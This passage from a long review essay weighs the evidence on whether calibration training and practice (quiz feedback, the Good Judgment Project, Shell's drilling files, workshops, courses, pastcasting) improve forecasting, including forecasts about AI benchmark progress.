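| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group had the lowest calibration error of the three groups and were much more careful about claiming certainty, so some effect of the training may have lasted for months. But they were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trained group may have done well only because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had practised on. The researchers were more sensitive to difficulty, but tried so hard to avoid overconfidence that they became the least confident group relative to their accuracy.

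A general habit of caution can do more harm than good when the questions change. Suppose a player practises on hard questions, gets 65% of the answers she feels 80% sure of right, and learns to say 65% instead. On easier questions, she might get 85% of such answers right. She would then be 20 points underconfident, rather than the five she would have been had she kept saying 80%, and her calibration error would be 0.04 rather than 0.0025. She can guard against this by practising on a mix of easy and hard questions and checking whether her confidence differs between them as much as her accuracy does.

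For questions about AI, lower confidence means moving forecasts towards 50%. This would have helped the superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, but it would hurt someone who correctly gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a far-fetched catastrophe.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kelly and Mandel's review lists many studies in which performance feedback improved calibration and a few in which it didn't. The results for outcome feedback are more mixed. Stone and Opel attribute some of these differences to what people learned about themselves from the outcomes.

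In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then saw the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others remained overconfident. In a 1997 experiment by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, perhaps because they felt they were doing better than they were. Petrusic and Baranski found that such feedback improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one. Outcome feedback may therefore help when it makes people notice that they are doing worse than they thought.

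Telling players their hit rate at each confidence level is more useful than only telling them which answers were right. A player who gets seven out of ten questions right may think she did well, unless she sees that she was 90% sure of all ten answers.

A lack of feedback about over- or underconfidence doesn't explain Martin and Mandel's result, because their third group received that feedback. One difference is that in the earlier experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants discussed their results with a researcher, and Stone and Opel's had to repeat the advice they had received. Participants who only see a number on a screen may ignore it or not know what to do about it. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a gain without an expert facilitator, so an expert facilitator can't be essential if their result is right.

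Feedback has less to correct when people are already close to calibrated, as about a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were on some tasks. This may also have been true of many of Martin and Mandel's participants. Differences in difficulty can also make training look better or worse than it is, because people tend to be overconfident when they get 50% to 70% of questions right and underconfident when they get more than 80% right. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European from American handwriting. People answered 71% of questions correctly with training and 51% without. Calibration was also better with training, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the task having become easier.

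More practice is unlikely to help much, since Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants gained almost nothing after the first round. How people answer may matter more. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident by looking for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen, so they asked participants to write down reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe this approach as moderately successful. Pastcasters could easily do the same, because they already have to weigh the evidence.

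Motivation may also be part of the explanation. *Developing expert political judgment*, a paper on training in forecasting tournaments, criticises earlier research for relying on students with little reason to master the task, and for testing them once instead of checking whether their gains lasted. People who practise AI forecasting in their spare time are probably more motivated. But the experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether motivation, advice or the choice of questions made the difference.

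### From quiz questions to forecasts

A player who becomes well calibrated on quiz questions may not carry the skill over to forecasts. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's original experiment, training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) trained people on general knowledge questions and found that they became less overconfident about their memory of an event they had witnessed, but their calibration and discrimination on the memory task didn't improve.

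Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training transfers to a professional subject, using 54 students and recent graduates of petroleum engineering. Participants gave 80% ranges for general knowledge questions. The researchers then sent 25 of them a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. The share of this group's ranges that contained the true value rose from 42% before the feedback to about 60% afterwards, still well short of 80%.

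On questions about petroleum engineering, the figure was about 50%. Roughly half of the improvement over the group's own starting point carried over to these questions. But the control group did just as well on them without any feedback, so there was no improvement relative to that group. The researchers suggest that participants may not have realised that the advice also applied to their own field. If so, reminding them might have helped.

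The study was small, and its groups were not equivalent. The researchers moved two participants who failed a quiz on the feedback into the control group, and 72% of the control group had already studied calibration, compared with 40% of the others. That earlier teaching doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect, since participants who had received it were no better calibrated than the rest. A forecaster who takes one calibration course and never practises again may also lose the benefit.

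Gruetzemacher and colleagues' football tournament is more encouraging, and it tested real forecasts. But every football team plays many games a season, while many important AI questions concern things that have never happened. Someone forecasting AI may therefore have a much weaker sense of which questions are easy and which are hard. The Good Judgment Project's one-hour training module used harder questions about world politics, but it taught reasoning as well as calibration.

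AI questions also tend to depend on one another, which makes calibration harder to judge. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she should expect to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. They conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

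Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims about AI in 2030, all of which will come true if investment keeps growing and fail if it doesn't. She thinks there is an 80% chance that investment will keep growing, so she gives each claim 80%. In 2030, either all ten will be true or none will. Neither result would show that her 80% was wrong, because she would have learned the outcome of only one uncertain event. Quiz questions about rivers and city populations are less closely linked, which is one reason they reveal overconfidence much faster.

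Pastcasters come closer to Kadane and Lichtenstein's first case, because they see each outcome before they make the next forecast. If a player learns that AI investment grew faster than he expected in 2023, he can use that when answering a question about 2024. A forecaster whose ten claims all resolve in 2030 doesn't get that chance. She can still avoid misreading her record by grouping claims that depend on the same development and counting each group as roughly one forecast, but then she has to wait even longer to find out whether she is calibrated.

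## Training and practice in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested the effects of training over a much longer period than most calibration experiments, which last hours or weeks and few of which involve real forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran tournaments in forecasting world politics. Five university-based teams entered. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so much better than the other four teams that IARPA stopped funding those teams after two years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and gave some of them, chosen at random, less than an hour of training.

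### How the experiment worked

*Developing expert political judgment* reports on four tournaments, each about nine months long. Each year, volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts at any time. The researchers used the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score, averaged over every day a forecast stood. Volunteers could see their score and rank, and they earned gift certificates for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

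People picked their own questions, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose the average score, where lower is better, is 0.6 on a hard question and 0.1 on an easy one. Someone who scores 0.5 on the hard question has beaten the average, while someone who scores 0.2 on the easy one has not, despite having the lower raw score. The researchers therefore standardised scores within each question, so that zero is average and a negative score is better than average.

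The researchers also dropped anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer in a year, which weakens the random assignment a little. If the training put off less committed volunteers, those left in the trained group would look better even if they had learned nothing. The paper gives group sizes only after this step, so readers can't check whether that happened.

### What an hour of training achieved

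Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four years. In the first year, the project tried two kinds of training, one in reasoning about probabilities and one in thinking through scenarios. It later combined them.

| Year | Untrained: people, average Brier score | Trained: people, average Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152, 0.42 | 119, 0.38 | 10% |
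| 1, scenario training | 152, 0.42 | 113, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194, 0.39 | 205, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116, 0.34 | 97, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131, 0.38 | 102, 0.35 | 7% |

The paper contradicts itself in two places. Its abstract gives gains of 6% to 11%, but the text and table give 12% for the second year. The text also swaps the two groups' figures for the fourth year, which would mean that training made people worse, while the table and the reported 7% improvement show that it made them better.

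A forecaster who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.42 on the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score, the same as the untrained group in the first year. To match the trained group's 0.38, a 10% improvement, she would have to say about 75% and be right that often.

The gain from training is also modest compared with the differences between forecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained forecaster did better than about 73% of untrained ones in the second year and about 61% in the fourth.

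Newcomers provide the best comparison because the choice to come back for another year could not skew their results. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10% in the second year, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the groups were small. Pooling the standardised scores from all three years gives trained newcomers an advantage nearly three standard errors above zero, which is unlikely to be luck.

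The untrained group did nothing in place of the training, so the trained group may simply have taken the tournament more seriously. But in the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, compared with 4.1 for untrained forecasters, and the difference was not significant.

### Which part of the training helped?

The first probability module used the acronym CHAMP, for comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. In the third year the researchers revised it after watching their best forecasters, added advice on politics, and called the result CHAMPS KNOW. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of its ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. For each principle, the table gives the average score of the forecasts for which it was ticked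 (lower is better) and the exercise that comes closest to practising it.

| Principle | Explanations | Average score | Closest exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C**omparison classes | 580 | 0.17 | Pastcasting |
| **H**unt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 | Pastcasting |
| **A**djust and update forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 | Neither |
| **M**athematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 | Fermi estimation |
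| **P**ost-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 | Both, if players review their answers |
| **S**elect the right questions | 330 | 0.26 | Neither |
| **K**now the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 | Pastcasting, on political questions |
| **N**orms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 | Pastcasting, on political questions |
| **O**ther perspectives | 531 | 0.63 | Neither |
| **W**ildcards and accidents | 400 | 0.40 | Neither |

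Comparison classes, which forecasters need to find base rates, were the only principle significantly linked to better forecasts. This is encouraging for pastcasting, where players constantly look for base rates. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, which could have affected the results. The researchers attribute the very poor score for post-mortems to people usually conducting them after a forecast has gone wrong. Similarly, AI Impacts points out in its review of the project that comparison classes might have scored well because the questions that have a good one may be easier.

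The paper says it used standardised scores here, which should have removed differences in difficulty. However, standardised scores should centre on zero, and every average in the table is well above that, so it is unclear what the numbers measure. The researchers also treated all explanations as independent, although a single volunteer could have written dozens of them.

A less-discussed result in the same data is that trained forecasters who ticked no box averaged 0.37, better than the 0.42 of those who ticked at least one. If applying the principles makes trained people more accurate, the forecasts where they said they applied them should have been better.

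The project never tested the ten principles one at a time. Its closest test was in the first year, when the probability and scenario modules helped equally. Both warned about biases, so much of the benefit may have come from that warning, or any hour of careful thought about forecasting may help. The researchers say they designed the training to win the tournament, not to find out which parts worked.

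The module contained neither a Fermi contest nor pastcasting, and splitting a question into parts is not among the ten principles. The training did include a small amount of calibration practice among its other material. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a short quiz in which people answered questions, stated their confidence and learned how accurate they had been.

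All the questions were about politics and economics, and they stayed open for an average of 114 days, according to Moore and colleagues. IARPA avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the tournament provides little evidence on whether training helps people judge unlikely catastrophes. The gain might still carry over to forecasting AI, since people who forecast well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the project's methods are general skills.

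Comparison classes may be harder to choose for AI, though. Someone forecasting when AI will do most office work could compare it with electrification, which took decades, or with benchmark scores, which have risen within months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Impacts review, later recommended that people stop using the term "outside view", the usual name for reasoning from comparison classes, because they were applying it too broadly.

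### More than better calibration

Moore and colleagues studied how confident forecasters were during the first three tournaments, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. For each forecast, they took the outcome the forecaster considered most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. Some volunteers worked alone, while others joined online teams of about 15, where they could share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

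| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overall overconfidence was 3% according to the abstract and 2.1 percentage points according to the text. Both figures are small compared with the 9% average in a review of earlier studies. Training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Trained teams were overconfident by less than one percentage point, but their advantage over untrained teams was not statistically significant.

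About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and a third from being right more often. This resembles the commercial course for intelligence analysts, which mainly made people more cautious. But the project's training warned against both overconfidence and excessive caution, and it lowered confidence by only about 1.5 percentage points.

Forecasters had the most to gain from being less certain in their most confident forecasts. They were certain of the outcome in 7.8% of forecasts, and 84% of these were correct. When they said 95%, they were right more often, 90% of the time.

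Better calibration can explain only a small part of the gain in Brier scores. Removing 4.3 points of overconfidence from every forecast would improve a score on the 0 to 2 scale by about 2 × 0.043², or 0.004, whereas training improved scores by 0.02 to 0.05. Some errors were larger than this average, such as those at 100%, but correcting them would add only about another 0.004. The scenario training supports the same conclusion, because it improved accuracy as much as the probability training did without affecting calibration.

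Most of the gain therefore probably came from better discrimination. This makes the result more useful for AI forecasters than those of the quiz-question experiments, where feedback on people's own records mostly changed their confidence.

### Did practice help?

Everyone in the tournament practised and received scores, so the experiment shows what training adds to practice but not what practice adds by itself. The closest substitute for a test of practice alone is to compare veterans with newcomers on the same year's questions. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In the third year, the veterans averaged 0.36, which was worse than the newcomers' 0.33.

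The project had moved its top 2% of forecasters into separate superforecaster teams, but losing them would worsen the remaining veterans' average by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The third-year result is less surprising because that year's new recruits included people from IARPA's other teams, who may have had two years of practice. The second-year result has no such explanation. If anything, the veterans should have had an advantage, since people who enjoy forecasting and do well at it are more likely to come back.

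Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with two or three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. In their results, they report that people improved within a year, but they deny this in their discussion.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects to improve through repetition alone. An untrained volunteer made about 87 forecasts in the first year, which would take a pastcaster around 15 hours at ten minutes each. But the volunteers waited weeks or months for most of their results, so the tournament can't show whether faster feedback, the supposed advantage of pastcasting, would have made a difference.

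*Developing expert political judgment* reports a more favourable result for what it calls targeted practice, the average number of forecasts a person makes on each question. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in three of the four years. Trained volunteers also updated more often than untrained ones. The gap was widest in the third year, at 4.3 forecasts per question versus 1.9.

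These findings are weaker than those on training because the researchers didn't assign anyone to update more. People chose how much to forecast, and those who returned to a question five times probably cared more about it, had more free time or followed the news more closely. Any of these could make them more accurate even if practice taught them nothing.

The scoring also directly rewards updating. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, two forecasters both start at 40%, and news on day 50 makes the event almost certain. One raises her forecast to 95% and the other forgets to update hers. If the event happens, the first scores about 0.36 and the second 0.72. A reader of the AI Impacts review raised this objection and asked for scores based only on people's first forecasts, which the paper doesn't give. Those scores would also be the most relevant to pastcasting, where players forecast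 each question once.

Frequent updating accounts for only part of the training's effect. The researchers estimate that it contributed 0.02 points to the trained group's advantage in both the first and third years, roughly a fifth of the total advantages of 0.12 and 0.09 on the standardised scale. This indirect effect was not significant in the other two years, although the researchers claim in their discussion that three of the four years support it.

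Allowing for differences in updating barely changed the estimated effect of training in any year. Trained forecasters were also more accurate at the start of each year, when they had had little time to update. Training therefore probably had some direct effect on judgment, although updating was a choice and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for that.

The size of updates matters as well as their number. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 forecasts from the same tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or restated their previous forecast. People who tended to change their forecasts rather than restate them also improved more over time. This is some evidence of learning, but it has the same weakness, because keen people may both update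 more and learn more.

### Selection or learning?

Superforecasters' success after their selection is mostly evidence that the project could find talented people, rather than that practice made them good. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and the correlation between people's accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65. On a bell curve, people in the top 2% are on average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should still be about 1.6 standard deviations better the following year, even if nobody learns anything.

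*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that intelligence, measured before people made any forecasts, consistently predicted their accuracy. The paper describes forecasting skill as a stable trait.

In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) try to measure forecasting skill without a tournament. The team, which includes researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, developed a one-hour test that they say explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. According to a newsletter post with the same title, accuracy is associated with recognising and extrapolating patterns, reasoning about probabilities and applying decision rules. The post adds that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

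Training can improve accuracy even when a test predicts it this well. If half of a group received training as effective as the project's in its first year, the difference between trained and untrained people would account for only about 5% of the variance in accuracy. Training that helped everyone equally would also leave their ranking unchanged.

The test could greatly reduce the number of participants needed to find out whether Fermi practice or pastcasting works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the project's in its fourth year, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. If everyone took the test first, and it also explained 75% of the variance in their later forecasts, about 50 in each group would be enough.

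## Reports from companies, courses and clubs

No trial of that kind seems to exist for Fermi practice or pastcasting. People have instead published accounts of similar exercises that they ran at work, in class or for fun. These help show whether people will do the exercises, what they enjoy and where the rules fail. They are poor evidence on whether anyone forecasts better afterwards, because few organisers compared their participants with similar people who hadn't practised.

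### Shell's old drilling files

The closest precedent for pastcasting comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell worried that its young geologists were too confident about where they would find oil or gas, which cost it millions of dollars in dry wells, according to *Managing Overconfidence* (Russo and Schoemaker, MIT Sloan Management Review, 1992). Shell gave the geologists files on sites it had already drilled, with the results removed. For each site, they estimated the probability of striking oil and gave a range for how much a successful well might produce. Then they learned what had happened.

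Before Shell trained its geologists, sites that they rated at 40% yielded oil less than 20% of the time. Afterwards, their 30% forecasts came true about three times in ten. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, a review for Open Philanthropy, takes the first result from a 2004 article by Rieber and the second from Russo and Schoemaker. He says only that the geologists are "reportedly" well calibrated. His quotation from Russo and Schoemaker seems to come from their encyclopedia entry *Overconfidence* (2016), which lists no Shell report among its references. There seems to be no published record of how many geologists Shell trained, for how long, or whether it compared them with untrained colleagues.

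The geologists' 40% forecasts were probably too high before the training. After only about 24 wells, a hit rate of just under 20% would be two standard errors below 40%. But the before and after figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers sites given a 40% chance of oil and the second covers sites given a 30% chance. A fair comparison would need the hit rate for 30% sites before the training, or for 40% sites afterwards. Both figures also measure only calibration, so they don't show whether the geologists got better at telling good sites from bad ones.

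Software may also explain some of the improvement in Shell's forecasts. *Comparison of Predrilling Predictions with Post-Drilling Outcomes, Using Shell's Prospect Appraisal System* (Sluijk and Parker, 1984) describes a computer model that Shell had used since 1975 to assess sites. Geologists entered probability distributions for features of a site, and the model adjusted some of them using statistics from past sites around the world. Drilling results showed that the geologists had done fairly well on the features that the model adjusted, but were still seriously overconfident about the others, such as whether the rock formed a trap that could hold oil. By 1984, then, either the training had not yet happened or it had left a large part of the problem unsolved.

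Even if the training worked as described, it may help AI forecasters less, because geologists have an easier task. Rieber notes that oil prospecting involves fewer variables and more reliable data than international politics. Rocks also don't change between the archived wells and the next one, so a base rate learned from the archive still holds. AI companies could still copy the method with their own records. Staff could read the plans for old experiments, estimate the chance that each one worked, and then check the result. Few of them would remember how other teams' minor projects turned out, whereas forecasters often already know the answers to famous AI questions, which is the main difficulty of pastcasting on them.

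Such a lack of evidence is common in the oil industry, not just at Shell. Welsh, Begg and Bratvold (2007) explain in *Efficacy of Bias Awareness in Debiasing Oil and Gas Judgments* that consultants run the industry's courses on bias, and that they aim to help their clients in confidence rather than to publish results. Welsh and colleagues therefore tested a similar course on 51 final-year students of petroleum engineering. The students gave 80% ranges for ten industry figures, such as daily American oil imports, before and after three hours of lectures on biases and how to counter them.

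On average, the students' ranges contained 2.6 of the ten true values before the lectures and 4.7 afterwards. Calibrated students would have averaged eight. The study had no control group, and some students may have widened their ranges just because they thought about the same questions twice. In an earlier study, people working in the industry scored 4.2 on the same questions, almost thirty years after a well-known paper warned the industry about overconfidence.

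The lectures did not reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The lecturers had told students to move their estimates of world oil reserves further from a suggested figure. The students who stayed closest to it were the most accurate, probably because the others didn't know enough to tell which way to move. Knowing about a bias is little help to a forecaster who has no better estimate, which is one reason to prefer exercises in which players look things up.

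### Hubbard's workshops

Hubbard Decision Research, which sells the calibration course that Kelly and Mandel tested on intelligence analysts, reports much better results. Its founder, Doug Hubbard, says his team has trained well over 1,000 people since 2001 in half-day workshops, where participants take several calibration tests in a row. By his account, 80% of them are calibrated after the fifth exercise. Another 10% improve significantly but fall just short of calibration, and the remaining 10% don't improve.

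Hubbard allows for luck when deciding who counts as calibrated. This is reasonable, but on a short test it also lets many poorly calibrated people pass. Suppose a test asks for twenty 90% ranges and passes anyone who gets at least 16 right. About 96% of calibrated people would pass, but so would about 41% of people whose ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time. The 80% figure is also for quiz questions that people answered just after several rounds of similar ones.

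Muehlhauser attended one of these courses online and found it inspiring. Two other participants, who seemed new to the idea of calibration, were grossly overconfident at first and perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. He doesn't say whether they were tested on questions they would have been underconfident about. Kelly and Mandel found that the course made analysts worse on questions of that kind, and the Behavioural Insights Team takes this result as a warning that training can overcorrect unless it suits the task and the person's starting bias.

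Hubbard also claims that the skill carries over to real forecasts, and his main evidence is about technology. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a firm that sold research on the computer industry. That January they judged 20 predictions about the industry true or false and stated their confidence. One was that Intel would release its 300 MHz Pentium chip by 1 June. Sixteen of Giga's clients, all chief information officers, judged the same predictions without training. The trained analysts were close to perfectly calibrated, while the clients were very overconfident.

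This report comes closest in this section to AI forecasting, because people who had practised on known answers then predicted developments in technology several months ahead. But Hubbard didn't assign the training at random. The analysts predicted the computer industry's future for a living, while the clients ran computer departments, so the two groups may have differed just as much before the course. Hubbard was also reporting on a product he sells. Muehlhauser, who points out the lack of random assignment, had not seen the study's details.

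Even a fair comparison might show only that the course had made people more cautious, which is what Kelly and Mandel concluded. Each group gave 320 answers about only 20 events, so a few surprises could have made a large difference. Giga could have trained a randomly chosen half of the analysts at no extra cost, which would have made the result far more convincing.

### A university course

The chapters by Hernandez and Ding and by Zhang and Ding come from a forecasting course that Jacob Steinhardt taught at Berkeley in early 2022. Students practised on questions with known answers and also made real forecasts. According to *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, the weekly homework included several forecasting questions and exercises in that week's skills, such as trend extrapolation or choosing a comparison class. On Fridays, students discussed what had worked. Their weekly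 forecasts counted towards a competition with a public leaderboard, and the instructors competed too.

One early class combined Fermi estimation with calibration training. Its worksheet, *Calibration Group Exercises* (2022), gave groups of two or three an hour to write 80% ranges for known quantities without using the internet. They estimated the number of American PhD graduates in mathematics, statistics and computer science in 2019, how much more computing power a dollar bought in 2000 than in 1900, and the weight of the stones in the Great Pyramid. Each question had a space for reasoning and intermediate estimates, so students could later find which part had gone wrong. They earned marks for taking part, not for accuracy, so they had no reason to cheat.

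An hour's answers say little about anyone's calibration, though, especially as group members could hand in the same ones.

Steinhardt claims in his notes that a few hours of calibration training is enough to turn intuitions into accurate probabilities, and that after this, forecasters' large errors mostly come from missing an important consideration. His example is a forecast, made on 17 January 2022, of how many Covid cases would be reported a week later. Someone could extrapolate the trend perfectly and still be far off because laboratories had a backlog of tests. If Steinhardt is right, forecasters should move on from quiz questions quickly and spend most of their time on exercises like pastcasting, where they have to find such considerations for themselves. The calibration studies fit the advice to move on quickly, since most of the gains came after just one round of feedback, but the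 advice to focus on exercises like pastcasting rests on his experience.

The notes describe the course as possibly the first of its kind in the world. They tell students "You're part of an experiment", but the course had no control group, and its students' results don't seem to have been published. When the notes appeared online, a reader asked what evidence the approach was based on and how much more accurate students could expect to become. Another reader passed the question on to Steinhardt, but nobody gave a figure.

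Steinhardt couldn't have answered that from the leaderboard alone, because the forecasting questions changed each week. He could have compared the class average with a crowd forecast on the same questions, at both the start and the end of term.

### A tournament in New Zealand

Organisers can also shorten the wait for feedback by asking about events only a day or two away. In 2021, an organiser of a four-day, 39-person retreat for effective altruists in New Zealand ran a forecasting tournament about the retreat itself. The organiser had joined two forecasting platforms years earlier but never made a forecast, because the questions were hard and not very engaging. The organiser thought nobody new to forecasting would study Italian politics for hours to get one piece of feedback six months later.

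On Thursday evening the players received 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone would kayak to a nearby island. They wrote each answer with a confidence of 50%, 60%, 80% or 99%. On Saturday evening they scored their own sheets, and the winner chose a charity to receive $100. The points were based on the log score, rounded so that players could add them by hand. A correct answer at 99% earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 60.

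The organiser later noticed a flaw in these rules. A miss at 99% loses so many points that anyone between about 73% and 94% sure gets a better expected score by saying 80%. But a player who is 91% sure would naturally round up to 99%, the nearest level allowed. Players who rounded this way therefore lost points for reasons unrelated to their judgment. More levels between 80% and 99% would have reduced the problem.

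Players also found that they could make their predictions come true. Four questions asked whether Ivan, one of the retreat's organisers, would take more than 50, 100, 150 or 200 photographs. One player answered "yes" to the last three at 99%, then promised Ivan a $100 donation for pressing the button on his phone, which he had set to take 500 pictures at once. Others predicted that exactly one person would lose a hat and began planning to steal one, but no hats went missing. The organiser had tried to write questions that players couldn't influence, but decided afterwards that the scheming was most of the fun. It is also somewhat realistic, since AI companies forecast their own release dates and then work to meet them, but winning this way doesn't make a player better calibrated.

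The median player did slightly better than chance, the average score was no better than chance, and the winner scored 54 out of a possible 200. Even a high score would have meant little, because seven of the 20 questions depended on two numbers, the number of Ivan's photographs and the number of active Covid cases in New Zealand. All nine people who returned a feedback form had enjoyed the tournament, and several called it the highlight of the retreat, but nobody tested whether they had learned anything.

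Two of the nine said they had exaggerated their confidence to improve their chance of winning, as the theory of first-place prizes predicts. The organiser proposed making the winner's donation equal to all players' combined points, so that everyone would want to score as well as possible. This would help, but players who care which charity gets the money would still want to come first. The organiser also wanted to record how players reached their forecasts, and to run the tournament again to see whether the same people did well. A group in Germany copied the format at its own weekend and said it went really well, so the tournament doesn't seem to depend on one enthusiastic host.

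### What users say about pastcasting

Most public comments on Sage's pastcasting site are positive, but some come from people who had hardly used it. One commenter recommended it to anyone who wanted to get better quickly at medium- or long-term forecasting, but admitted to not having used it much and asked for a review by someone who had.

The user who couldn't tell whether it helped more than ordinary forecasting had used it only "a bit, but not loads". Still, this user's complaints about the search and about half-remembered outcomes point to problems that an experiment reporting only average scores might not have revealed.

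Users can't tell from experience alone whether pastcasting works. They won't notice an improvement of a few percentage points because their results vary so much from question to question, and they may feel sharper because they enjoy the game, even if their forecasts are no better. Sage's site scored every forecast against the crowd, so its records could provide better evidence if Sage kept them. The analysis would have to follow the same players over time. Suppose half the players average 0.1 points above the crowd and half average 0.1 below it. If the weaker half gets discouraged and leaves, the site's average rises from zero to 0.1 although nobody has learned anything. Comparing each remaining player's first hundred questions with their next hundred would avoid that mistake, provided that the crowd was no easier to beat on the later questions.

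## How practised forecasters have done on AI questions

There is no trial of either exercise on live AI questions, so the closest evidence is the record of superforecasters, who have practised mostly on questions about world politics. If general forecasting skill carries over to AI, they should do well on AI questions. So far they have done about as well as AI experts on some of these questions and clearly worse on others.

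### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and experts the same questions. Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about AI systems' results on MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group put on what happened.

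| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each outcome less likely than not.

These four failures may be closer to one, because the same improvement in language models drove all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were as closely linked as the figures allow, the chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, the same as for the Olympiad alone. We can't tell from the data which figure is nearer the truth, because AI progress between 2022 and 2025 happened only once.

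Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups among them differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Their advantage may have come from effort or education as much as from practice.

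The superforecasters' caution helped them on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50; the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more wrong about AI.

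### Who saw the benchmark scores coming?

Jacob Steinhardt, who taught the Berkeley forecasting course, had begun a similar test a year earlier. In August 2021 he paid for forecasts, through the platform Hypermind, of the best AI scores on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% by mid-2022. It was 50.3%, mostly because of Minerva, a language model that raised the record from about 7%.

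Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for mid-2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he found that the true scores fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. He ranked Metaculus's crowd forecast about level with his own, followed by the 2022 tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind's forecasters. The tournament groups' questions hadn't resolved yet, so he judged those groups by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with the latest crowd forecast.

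Their early forecasts for MATH show how much missing one piece of news can matter. At the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters were 95% sure that no system would score above 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50% around the time they were forecasting. They raised their forecasts sharply at the second stage, but still predicted lower scores than the experts did. Steinhardt suggests that the superforecasters may have run out of time at the first stage, and that the experts may have looked better only because they had heard about Minerva.

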